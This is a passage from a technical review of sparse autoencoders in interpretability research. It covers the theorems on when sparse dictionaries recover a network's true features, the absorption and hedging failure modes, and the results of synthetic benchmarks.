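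## Mathematical results on when the true features can be recovered

Some dictionaries don't allow ties like the one between the two descriptions of $(3, 1)$, and mathematicians know fairly precisely which ones. Their theorems address two separate questions. The first is whether each activation has only one sparse description when the dictionary is known. The second is whether the activations alone determine the dictionary. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder hoping to find the network's own features needs both answers to be yes.

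### One sparse description per activation

Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, and let $\alpha$ be a list of $m$ strengths, so that the weighted sum is $A\alpha$. A list is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. Under the spark condition, two different $k$-sparse lists never produce the same activation:

$$A\alpha = A\beta \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha = \beta \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } \alpha, \beta .$$

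If the condition fails for some pair, the difference $\alpha - \beta$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $A$ maps it to zero, so some set of at most $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly dependent. The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, and the condition holds exactly when the spark of $A$ is larger than $2k$.

The toy dictionary of $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has a spark of 3, because no two of its directions are parallel but $d_1 + d_2 = 1.41\,d_3$. One-term descriptions are therefore unique, so $2.83\,d_3$ is the only one for $(2,2)$. A guarantee that two-term descriptions are unique would require a spark above 4. The point $(3,1)$ has two such descriptions, with coefficients $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 1.41)$. They differ by $(1, 1, -1.41)$, which adds nothing to the point because $d_1 + d_2 - 1.41\,d_3 = 0$.

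In a space of $n$ dimensions any $n+1$ directions are dependent, so $k$ can't exceed $n/2$. That leaves plenty of room when $n$ is 4,096 and $k$ is 50. Near-dependence is the more pressing worry, because real reconstructions contain errors, and if a few directions almost cancel, a tiny error can switch one description for a very different one. The restricted isometry property rules this out. It requires $A$ to roughly preserve the length of every vector with few non-zero entries:

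$$(1-\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2 \le \lVert Av \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2 \qquad \text{for all } 2k\text{-sparse } v, \text{ with } \delta < 1 .$$

Uniqueness needs only the lower half, $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for some $\gamma > 0$. Two $k$-sparse lists that both reconstruct an activation to within $\epsilon$ then differ by at most $2\epsilon/\gamma$. The toy dictionary fails for $k = 2$ because $v = (1, 1, -1.41)$ has length 2 but $Av$ is zero, so no positive $\gamma$ works.

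Random directions do very well here. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, recall that they satisfy the spark condition with very high probability once

$$n \ge C\,k \log(m/k)$$

for a constant $C$. With 50 active directions out of 65,536, $k \log(m/k)$ is about 360, so 4,096 dimensions suffice if $C$ is below 11 or so. A trained dictionary offers no such comfort. Computing the spark of a large matrix is NP-hard, so in practice nobody can check, and training may well add exactly the kind of direction that breaks the condition, such as "sidewalktree" next to "sidewalk" and "tree".

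### One dictionary for all the activations

When the dictionary is unknown, the data can't determine the order or scale of its directions. Reordering the directions along with their strengths gives the same data, as does doubling a direction while halving its strengths. "Unique" here means unique apart from order and scale.

When $k = 1$, each activation uses one dictionary term, so it lies on the line through one true direction. An alternative dictionary that also represents each activation with one term must have a direction along each of those lines. If it has no more directions than the true dictionary, the two are the same. When $k = 2$, the activations fill planes, each spanned by two true directions. If $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are linearly independent, the plane through $d_1$ and $d_2$ meets the plane through $d_1$ and $d_3$ in the line along $d_1$, so intersecting the planes gives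 the directions. It remains to prove that an alternative dictionary must have the same planes.

*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proves a theorem of this kind. It requires both dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition, and every activation to use exactly $k$ directions. The data must also include at least $k+1$ activations for every set of $k$ directions. Any $k+1$ activations that use the same set must span $k$ dimensions, and any $k+1$ that use different sets must span $k+1$.

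Hillar and Sommer removed the assumptions about the rival dictionary, but their result requires more data. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ directions out of $m$, and their counting argument assumes that each choice occurs in $k\binom{m}{k}$ activations. The rival dictionary has only $\binom{m}{k}$ sets of $k$ directions, so at least $k$ of the activations for each true choice must share one rival set. Those $k$ activations span the true subspace and also lie in the rival one, so the two subspaces coincide.

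For 10 directions taken 2 at a time, the 2006 theorem needs 135 activations and the later one needs 4,050. For 65,536 directions taken 50 at a time, even the smaller count is about $10^{178}$. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and a better proof could lower them. But both theorems require the features to appear in every combination, and most sets of 50 features will never appear together in one sentence of text.

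### Why a smaller dictionary needs longer descriptions

The classical theorems compare dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, whereas in practice nobody knows either number. Peng and colleagues let both vary. Their starting point is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, which they state as a postulate:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) \qquad \text{for every input } x .$$

Here $x$ is a text, $f(x)$ is the activation it produces, and $z(x)$ lists the strengths of $M$ true features. The strengths are non-negative, and at most $K$ of them are non-zero. The columns of $A$ have length 1, and $A$ satisfies the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for vectors with up to $2K$ non-zero entries. The model has no error term.

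The condition on $A$ settles the puzzle of the vector $(2,2)$ by assumption. If $K$ is 2 or more, no true direction can be an exact combination of two others, so "sidewalktree" cannot be a true feature alongside "sidewalk" and "tree" if it points along their sum. "Hot dog" can be a true feature alongside "hot" and "dog" only if its direction lies outside their plane.

Theorem 1 also assumes richness, meaning that for any set of $K$ features, the strengths that occur do not all fit into finitely many subspaces of dimension less than $K$. With two features, the assumption would fail if "tree" were always exactly twice as strong as "sidewalk". No finite sample can be rich in this sense when $K$ is 2 or more, so the theorem applies to the set of all possible texts, not to a training set.

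Now take any rival dictionary of size $m$ that describes every activation exactly with at most $k$ terms, and that satisfies the same isometry condition for its own $k$. Then:

- $k$ is at least $K$;
- if $m = M$ and $k = K$, the rival is the true dictionary in a different order;
- if $m < M$, then $k$ is at least $2K$.

The toy dictionary is a valid example if only one of its three features is active at a time, so that $K = 1$. Without $d_3$, an activation along $d_3$ needs two terms, $0.71\,d_1 + 0.71\,d_2$, instead of one. The theorem doesn't cover larger dictionaries that use $K$ or more terms.

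The proof begins by showing that the span of any $K$ true directions lies inside the span of some $k$ rival directions. Otherwise, finitely many smaller subspaces would cover it, contradicting the richness assumption. It follows that $k \ge K$, and for equal sizes the intersection argument completes the proof. To rule out a smaller rival, Peng and colleagues draw a graph that links each true direction to the rival directions needed to write it. Matching every true direction to a different rival direction among its links would prove $m \ge M$. By Hall's marriage theorem, such a matching exists if every group of true directions is linked to at least as many rival directions as it has members.

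Groups of up to $2K$ pass because they are linearly independent. For larger groups, the proof uses the fact that any $K$ true directions together have links to at most $k$ rivals. If a larger group failed, one could arrange a minimal failing group as a tree in which every edge stands for a different rival direction. A subtree with $2K$ edges has $2K+1$ members, which can be split into two sides so that every edge joins one side to the other. The smaller side then has at most $K$ members but links to at least $2K$ rivals, which is a contradiction if $k < 2K$.

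If the true directions are in general position, the price of a smaller dictionary is usually far higher than a factor of two. For almost every choice of $A$, a smaller exact dictionary that still has more than $n$ directions needs

$$k \ge 1 + (n-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M} .$$

In 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary 10% too small would need more than 400 terms for some inputs, however small $K$ is, because a dictionary with few directions and few terms per input has too few adjustable numbers to match $M$ arbitrary targets. But training doesn't produce random directions, and related features probably point in related directions.

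### Common features first

Real dictionaries are too small and leave errors, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, was made for this case. It concerns a dictionary of size $m < M$ that uses at most $K$ terms and whose average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all the features after the $m$ most common. Then the dictionary recovers every feature with

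$$p_i \ge C\,T(m) .$$

Recovery means that some learned direction lies within any chosen tolerance of the true one, and that the corresponding latent, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs as the true feature. The constant $C$ depends on the tolerance and on $K$, but not on $m$ or $M$.

The inputs must meet three conditions. Every input activates exactly $K$ features. Whenever one feature is active, each other feature has at least some fixed chance of being off, which excludes pairs that always occur together. For every set of features that occurs, the strengths cover all combinations of values from 0 to 1, without gaps or spikes. The learned dictionary must satisfy the isometry condition too, which ordinary SAE training does not enforce.

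The proof compares the learned dictionary with one that keeps the $m$ most common features and drops the rest. That dictionary's error is at most $K\,T(m)$, so a near-optimal dictionary can't be much worse, and it must reconstruct most of the common feature sets well. Activations from one true subspace could use different learned directions if they are far apart, but the isometry condition forces nearby activations to have similar descriptions. Peng and colleagues therefore take smaller and smaller balls until all the activations in a ball use the same $K$ learned directions, whose span must then nearly match the true subspace. Intersecting the spans of all the sets that contain feature $i$ leaves a single learned direction close to $a_i$.

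If the frequency of a feature falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed features grows like $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees only 10 times as many. Peng and colleagues recover far more than that in simulations and say that the bound is not tight. It is in fact extremely loose. Even with every other parameter at its most favorable, the constant $C$ in their proof exceeds $10^{19}$ for $K = 2$ and has more than 7,000 digits for $K = 50$. With $K = 2$, the guarantee would start only once the combined frequency of the features left out fell below one in $10^{19}$ inputs. Theorem 2 gives a reason to expect dictionaries to find common features first, but its numerical guarantee is too weak to be usable.

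It also requires the right $K$. The simulations suggest some leeway, but the proof has none.

### Parents and children

Regularity excludes hierarchies, such as a comma feature that is never active without a punctuation feature. Theorem 3 covers a simple kind of hierarchy, in which features come in families of one parent and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. Each child has at least some fixed chance of being the active one, and the strengths again spread over every combination. The guarantee is the same as before, except that $T(m)$ is replaced by the total frequency of the families after the first $m/3$, since each family takes up three latents. The proof again intersects spans, using the fact that all the sets containing the parent share one learned direction and all the sets containing a given child share two.

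What the dictionary recovers here is when each feature is active, not the child's direction. Peng and colleagues show why with an identity. If the parent has direction $a_p$ and strength $z_p$, and the child has $a_c$ and $z_c$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p) .$$

The right-hand side has a different child direction, but both terms are active on the same inputs as before, so no data can show which side uses the true features.

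Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion: a parent and its child can never both survive in an optimal dictionary. He studies the version with an L1 penalty and assumes a perfect encoder. Suppose that the parent lies along $d_1$, the child along $d_2$, and the activation is $(2, 1)$. Then

$$(2, 1) = 2\,d_1 + 1\,d_2 \qquad \text{and also} \qquad (2,1) = 1\,d_1 + 1.41\,d_3 .$$

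The strengths add up to 3 in the first description and 2.41 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the child's direction is tilted towards the parent's. Tilting lowers the penalty at every angle, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. The tilting can continue until the parent's remaining strength reaches zero on some input where the child fires, so that the parent no longer fires whenever the child does. This is called absorption, and it follows from the penalty regardless of what the network does.

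Dorrell's general condition covers all pairs of latents. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their strengths, $\bar z_2$ the mean of $z_2$, and $\theta$ the angle between their directions. At an optimum,

$$-\cos\theta \;\text{ lies within the range of }\; \frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1 \;\text{ over the inputs with } z_1 = 0 .$$

If latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador", then $z_2$ is zero whenever $z_1$ is. The range shrinks to the single value $-1$, and the condition holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, which makes the two directions identical. Two independent features usually satisfy the condition at any angle, because each takes on its full range of strengths while the other is off. So do mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish", provided each is absent from at least half of the inputs.

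The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Peng and colleagues cap the number of terms at the true $K$ and do not penalize strength, so a tilt has no benefit in their setting. They also assume that some inputs combine a strong child with an arbitrarily weak parent. On those inputs, a large tilt would require a negative strength, which they do not allow. An SAE with an L1 penalty is closer to Dorrell's setting, and a TopK SAE is closer to that of Peng and colleagues, as long as its $k$ is not too small. Neither theorem establishes how closely the strength of "comma" tracks the strength of "punctuation" in a real model, so this has to be measured.

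### What the penalty does to wide dictionaries

Under an L1 penalty, a wide enough dictionary can lose the true features, although Theorem 2 suggests that larger dictionaries find more of them. If an activation uses two directions, a single new direction pointing straight at it gives the same reconstruction with a smaller total strength, as $d_3$ did for $(2,2)$. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, there is always an optimal dictionary in which each activation uses only one. The latents then correspond to rays in the data, which are lines running outward from a central point, and features that combine freely are replaced by their combinations. The postulate of Peng and colleagues excludes this outcome because such a dictionary contains dependent directions, but the L1 penalty allows it. Real dictionaries are far too narrow to have one latent per activation, but splitting doesn't stop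 by itself as they get wider.

A dictionary can represent even a single one-dimensional feature with two latents. If a quantity takes its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, the best dictionary gives it one latent. Otherwise the best dictionary uses two latents that point in opposite directions, one for high values and one for low, so counting latents would count the feature twice. Dorrell uses this to explain the opposite pairs that other researchers found in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, whose latents were active on 10–50% of the data.

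### What a one-pass encoder loses

All these results assume the best possible strengths for each activation, whereas an SAE has to compute strengths in one pass. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, with no offsets and no sparsity penalty. They prove that the true directions minimize the reconstruction loss if the overlapping directions form regular shapes, like the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues. Even with the true directions, however, the SAE can compute the wrong strengths.

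In one of their examples, three directions in a plane lie 120 degrees apart and the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the three directions add up to zero. Subtracting 0.3 from every strength therefore leaves the activation unchanged, and no method can tell the true strengths from $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$. But the encoder also misses $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, which reproduces the activation exactly and which orthogonal matching pursuit would find. It does so because it takes one inner product per direction, and each active feature lowers the inner products of the others.

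Cui and colleagues also prove that the SAE recovers every feature as the features become so sparse that two almost never occur together, provided that no two true directions form an acute angle. In a model with 10,000 independent features, each would have to be active on far fewer than one input in 10,000. Using an SAE with 50 or 100 active latents per token assumes instead that many features occur together. Cui and colleagues conclude that "full disentanglement is mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity", but this claim is stronger than their theorems, which cover one kind of encoder and one family of arrangements. In the example above, a better encoder removes much of the failure.

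### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) allows separate encoder and decoder weights and includes transcoders and crosscoders. It proves that when there are more latents than features, the equations for zero loss have many solutions, some of which contain none of the true features. For example, suppose the true features are $d_1 = (1,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1)$, which are never active together, and an SAE has three latents along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with matching detecting vectors. An activation of $(1,0)$ produces strengths of 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and $(0,1)$ produces 0.71, 0 and 0.71. Both are reconstructed perfectly, but every latent is at least 45 degrees from each feature.

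But this solution uses two latents where one would do. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ can't represent it, and the L1 penalty on it is 1.41 instead of 1. So the result doesn't contradict the classical theorems, which compare only dictionaries that are equally sparse. It shows that when the sparsity limit is loose, low error doesn't prove that an SAE has recovered the true features.

Tang and colleagues also examine where training can get stuck. In their smallest example, one latent responds to both of two features, the other latent is dead, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. They call such points partial minima and prove that they exist for every way of lumping features together that an encoder can realize, including patterns that look like absorption. But training changes the encoder and decoder together, so it may escape these points, and the proof doesn't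 establish how often training ends there. In the small example, a single live latent can't do better anyway, so the obstacle is the dead one. This is consistent with their finding that reinitializing dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

These proofs use an approximate loss that counts only inputs with one active feature. If each of $M$ features is off with probability at least $S$, the error of the approximation is at most $M^2(1-S)^2$ times the largest squared reconstruction error. This bound is small only when most inputs have no active features, so the theory again applies only under extreme sparsity.

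### The assumptions about networks and training

The proof checker Lean has verified the theorems of Peng and colleagues, so any doubt about them concerns the assumptions. No theorem can establish that a real network satisfies the postulate, which is demanding because it requires exact equality for every possible input, with the same $K$ for all of them, and involves a matrix $A$ that nobody can inspect. SAEs always leave some reconstruction error. This could mean that the dictionary is too small or badly trained, or that part of the activation isn't a sparse sum, and the size of the error doesn't distinguish these cases.

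Peng and colleagues argue that known counterexamples to the linear hypothesis, such as the circle of weekdays, may be compatible with it, because several ordinary features whose strengths rise and fall together can trace out a curve. This also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They test some of its predictions, such as that dictionaries of different sizes share features, and find mostly favorable results in two embedding models (which turn a whole text into one vector). They have not yet tested the residual stream, where most SAEs are used.

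The theorems also don't show that training gets near the optimum, though Dorrell has some encouraging evidence. Among 3,700 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, he found no pair that violated his condition, but the same SAE did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. So the condition can fail, and training had produced an SAE that met it. But the condition is only necessary, so a dictionary can meet it without being optimal.

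Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data built to satisfy the linear hypothesis, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and about 10 active at a time. A TopK SAE with 16,000 latents found 85% of the features, where a match required a cosine similarity above 0.95. A ReLU SAE of the same size found none. Its best matches had an average similarity of 0.21, compared with about 0.15 expected from 16,000 random directions.

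## Experiments in which the true features are known

To check whether training finds the true features, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They can build artificial activations from directions they chose, so they know every direction and its strength in each activation. They can also use a property of real text that anyone can label, such as the first letter of a word. The labels show when the property is present, but not whether the network represents it as a single feature.

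### The first synthetic tests

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the first approach in 2022, in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew twice as many random feature directions as the space had dimensions, and made each artificial activation by adding up a few of them with random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an L1-penalized SAE on these activations alone.

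To score recovery, they took each true direction $d_i$, found the learned direction $\hat d_j$ with the highest cosine similarity to it, and averaged the results over all $M$ true directions:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_j \; (\hat d_j \cdot d_i) .$$

This "mean max cosine similarity" is 1 if the learned dictionary contains every true direction. It does not penalize surplus learned directions, so a dictionary can score 1 even if many of its latents match no true direction.

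The SAE recovered nearly all the features, but only when the penalty was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. With a smaller penalty, it could reconstruct the activations well from the wrong directions. Dictionary size mattered less. Dictionaries with one to eight times the true number of features recovered almost all of them, but larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, so the two settings had to be tuned together.

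Nobody can compute this score for a real network. Conjecture therefore proposed training dictionaries of different sizes and checking whether they agree, reasoning that there are many possible wrong dictionaries but only one right one. This argument fails if training pushes every dictionary towards the same mistake. Conjecture's data had correlated features but none that occur only when another feature does. That turned out to be the most important case, and Conjecture could not have detected a shared mistake in it using this data.

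### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, both using four features at right angles to one another and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. In the second experiment, one feature occurred only together with another, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". The latent for the general feature then stopped firing when the specific feature was present, and the latent for the specific feature learned the sum of the two directions. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

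This is the absorption that L1 theory predicts, and their proof shows how an encoder can produce it. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for the word "short" is then $u + v$, and for other words with S it contains $u$ without $v$. Now let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 set the degree of absorption:

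| Latent | Detecting vector | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | $u - \delta v$ | $u$ |
| "short" | $v$ | $v + \delta u$ |

On "short", the first latent has strength $(u - \delta v) \cdot (u + v) = 1 - \delta$ and the second has strength 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v ,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to prefer the clean solution, $\delta = 0$. But the strengths add up to $2 - \delta$, so the L1 penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short" at all. The proof lets the second direction grow longer than 1. If its length stays at 1, as in most SAEs, the total falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so the incentive remains.

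Absorption can still occur without the L1 penalty, because it frees a latent that a TopK or BatchTopK SAE can use to describe something else. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features.

Absorption can also be partial. If the general feature varies in strength, a single combined direction can't fit every case, so the general latent fires weakly to make up the difference. In one run, this latent had a strength of 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. Absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy either. In another run, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent still dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

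### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by a few solved examples. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on the activations at the word and looked for the latent in each Gemma Scope SAE that best matched the classifier. No SAE did as well as the classifiers. That alone is weak evidence against SAEs, because the classifiers were trained on the labels, but how the latents failed is more informative.

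One SAE for layer 3 has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on every word in a list of such words except "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

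Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S direction from this latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. Someone who looked only at passages where the main latent fires would label it "starts with S" and not notice the S words it misses. Such misses would be a serious problem for a latent meant to detect every instance of bias or deception.

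Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate in order to count such cases:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words on which another latent has absorbed the letter}}{\text{words whose letter the classifier detects}} .$$

A word counts as absorbed if the classifier detects the letter, none of the letter's main latents fires, and one other latent both points slightly in the classifier's direction and has by far the largest effect on the answer. A letter can have several main latents. For example, one SAE has separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This is ordinary feature splitting, which isn't included in the rate as an error.

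They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some that they trained on two other models. The rate was higher for larger dictionaries and for sparser SAEs, and it varied widely between letters. This qualifies the 2022 result that a dictionary can safely be much too large, which came from data without hierarchies. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. The rate also can't be measured beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activation at the word has little effect on the answer.

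*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, avoids this limit by measuring how much each latent contributes along the classifier's direction. This version also detects partial absorption, but it no longer provides evidence that the model uses the contribution. *Tree SAE* (2026) applies the first-letter test to an SAE designed to learn hierarchies, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

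All these versions assume that the network has a general feature for each letter. Zeroing a latent shows that a direction matters for spelling, but not that the network computes "short" and "starts with S" as two separate features. If the network stores some spellings word by word, a "short" latent that includes the first letter could describe it accurately. Either way, the main latent is an unreliable detector of the property in its label.

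### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), SAEs with too few latents merged correlated features, so making the dictionary smaller to avoid absorption can cause a different problem. The simplest case has one latent and two features at right angles, a parent that occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with its child on 10%. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child on 10% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.07, because the tilt adds a little error when the parent occurs alone but removes more when both features occur.

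A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because the latent fires on the same inputs either way. The penalty can help when the second feature sometimes occurs alone, since a tilted latent would then fire on additional inputs. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative component of the second, which the penalty doesn't prevent either. When the features were independent, the single latent learned one of them cleanly, but the SAE's constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ included some of the other.

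Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error, but worsens absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity.

Hedging is harder to measure in a language model, because nobody knows which features are missing from the dictionary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to trained SAEs, then trained them further alongside copies without the additions. They measured how far the extra latents had shifted the old directions, and compared the shift along the new directions with the shift along random ones. If the old latents had contained pieces of features that now had their own latents, the shift should be larger along the new directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the difference was greatest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero with 65,536.

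In one case, a single added latent came to fire on style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces links to style sheets. This fits hedging well, but the measure can't show whether either latent matches a feature of the network.

The nested loss in Matryoshka SAEs reduces absorption but makes hedging worse, because the inner levels are in effect small dictionaries. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner level a weight of 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel out. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing and some other scores. A single set of weights is unlikely to suit every feature, because the balance depends on how often each child occurs with its parent.

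### Concepts that do not fit the encoder

Absorption and hedging depend on which features occur together, but Hindupur and colleagues studied failures that depend on where concepts lie in activation space. Suppose that small, medium and large objects produce activations at 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. One ReLU or JumpReLU latent can pick out the large objects and another the small ones, but no single latent can pick out the medium ones, because that would take two boundaries. An encoder that separates concepts by angle can't tell any of them apart.

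Researchers tested SAEs first on artificial data, then in partly artificial experiments with the activations of real models, and finally on natural datasets. They also designed an SAE for concepts that no flat boundary can separate and for concepts that take up different numbers of dimensions. It found some concepts that the usual types had missed. The experiments on artificial data show that the encoder causes such failures. How often they occur in a language model depends on how its concepts are laid out, which is unknown.

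### The synthetic benchmarks of 2026

The early synthetic experiments used only a few features or data made for a single study, so their results are hard to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger shared test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a child occurs only with its parent and never with its siblings. There are also weaker correlations, and some features are hundreds of times more common than others. (David Chanin is also the first author of the studies on absorption and hedging, so much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers.)

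They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries trained on real networks are probably too small as well. One of their scores is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, with each latent paired with a different feature. Another is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its closest true feature.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, with a top F1 score of about 0.88, even though their reconstructions were poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs did somewhat worse and scored about the same as each other. SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder had the best reconstructions but recovered the features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the directions overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because they had learned to exploit chance overlaps between directions.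 The good reconstructions that Costa and colleagues obtained with this encoder on handwritten digits are therefore not evidence that it finds better features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which is mainly about random baselines, ran four types of SAE on the same benchmark and put Matryoshka last. It measured recovery by mean max cosine similarity, for which random directions would score about 0.15:

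| SAE type | Recovery, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 100 | Variance explained, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.840 |

The Matryoshka result contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, but plain TopK's first place doesn't, because they did not test it. The two studies differed in how they scored recovery and how they trained their SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adapted their Matryoshka and JumpReLU training to synthetic data of this kind, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reused the settings of an earlier experiment. The ranking of SAE types therefore seems to depend on tuning and on the choice of score, even when the true features are known.

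Researchers can also use known features to check the tests they run on real models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five types on the synthetic data. The average similarity between their latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Yet almost all of them scored above 99% on a sparse probing test, in which a classifier detects a true feature from 16 latents. An SAE can therefore get a near-perfect probing score even when its directions are quite inaccurate.

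Another common test, spurious correlation removal, did much worse. It checks whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Chanin included an ideal SAE with the features' true directions and exact strengths. At the test's usual setting, this ideal SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

### From synthetic data to real networks

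An SAE may miss features in a language model because the model doesn't store them as directions. That can't explain failures on the synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench*, where every feature is a direction by construction. Linear classifiers trained with labels detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, so the information was available in linear form. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are the bottleneck. But the size of the dictionary must also contribute, since 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features separately and hedging then lowers the error. The same researchers had found earlier that a wrong sparsity level also leads to wrong features.

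Success on synthetic data would be much weaker evidence about real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They estimate that the feature directions in their synthetic data overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but a billion is only a guess at the number of features. They also place the directions almost at random, whereas related features in a real model probably have related directions.

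The benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models, which counts in its favor. Matryoshka SAEs score well on it despite poor reconstruction, SAEs do worse than classifiers trained with labels, and allowing more active latents makes each latent miss fewer cases but produce more false positives. However, other artificial data might reproduce these patterns equally well.

Some conclusions depend on the properties of the data. Matryoshka SAEs usually still recovered the true features best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. But when they made feature strengths vary much more, ordinary L1 SAEs learned the most accurate directions, which they could not explain. Chanin found an even larger effect on spurious correlation removal. Its scores had a rank correlation with true recovery of 0.90 when strengths varied more and −0.10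 when features were more frequent, although each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

Researchers can avoid artificial data by building the reference dictionary from a real model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did this for a single language task, using labels to compute the dictionary's directions. SAEs trained on the same activations can then be compared with this dictionary, but researchers have to decide beforehand which properties the task involves.

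## Choosing the sparsity level

Researchers training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) must choose how many latents can be active at once, either directly, by fixing that number (k), or indirectly, by setting the size of a penalty. They know how many features are active in synthetic data but not in a language model, and published SAEs range from about 10 to about 1,000 active latents per token.

### Error keeps falling as k rises

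Researchers usually compare types of SAE by training each at several sparsity levels and plotting reconstruction error against L0. These curves show which type has the lower error at a given L0, but not which L0 to use, because the error keeps falling as more latents become active.

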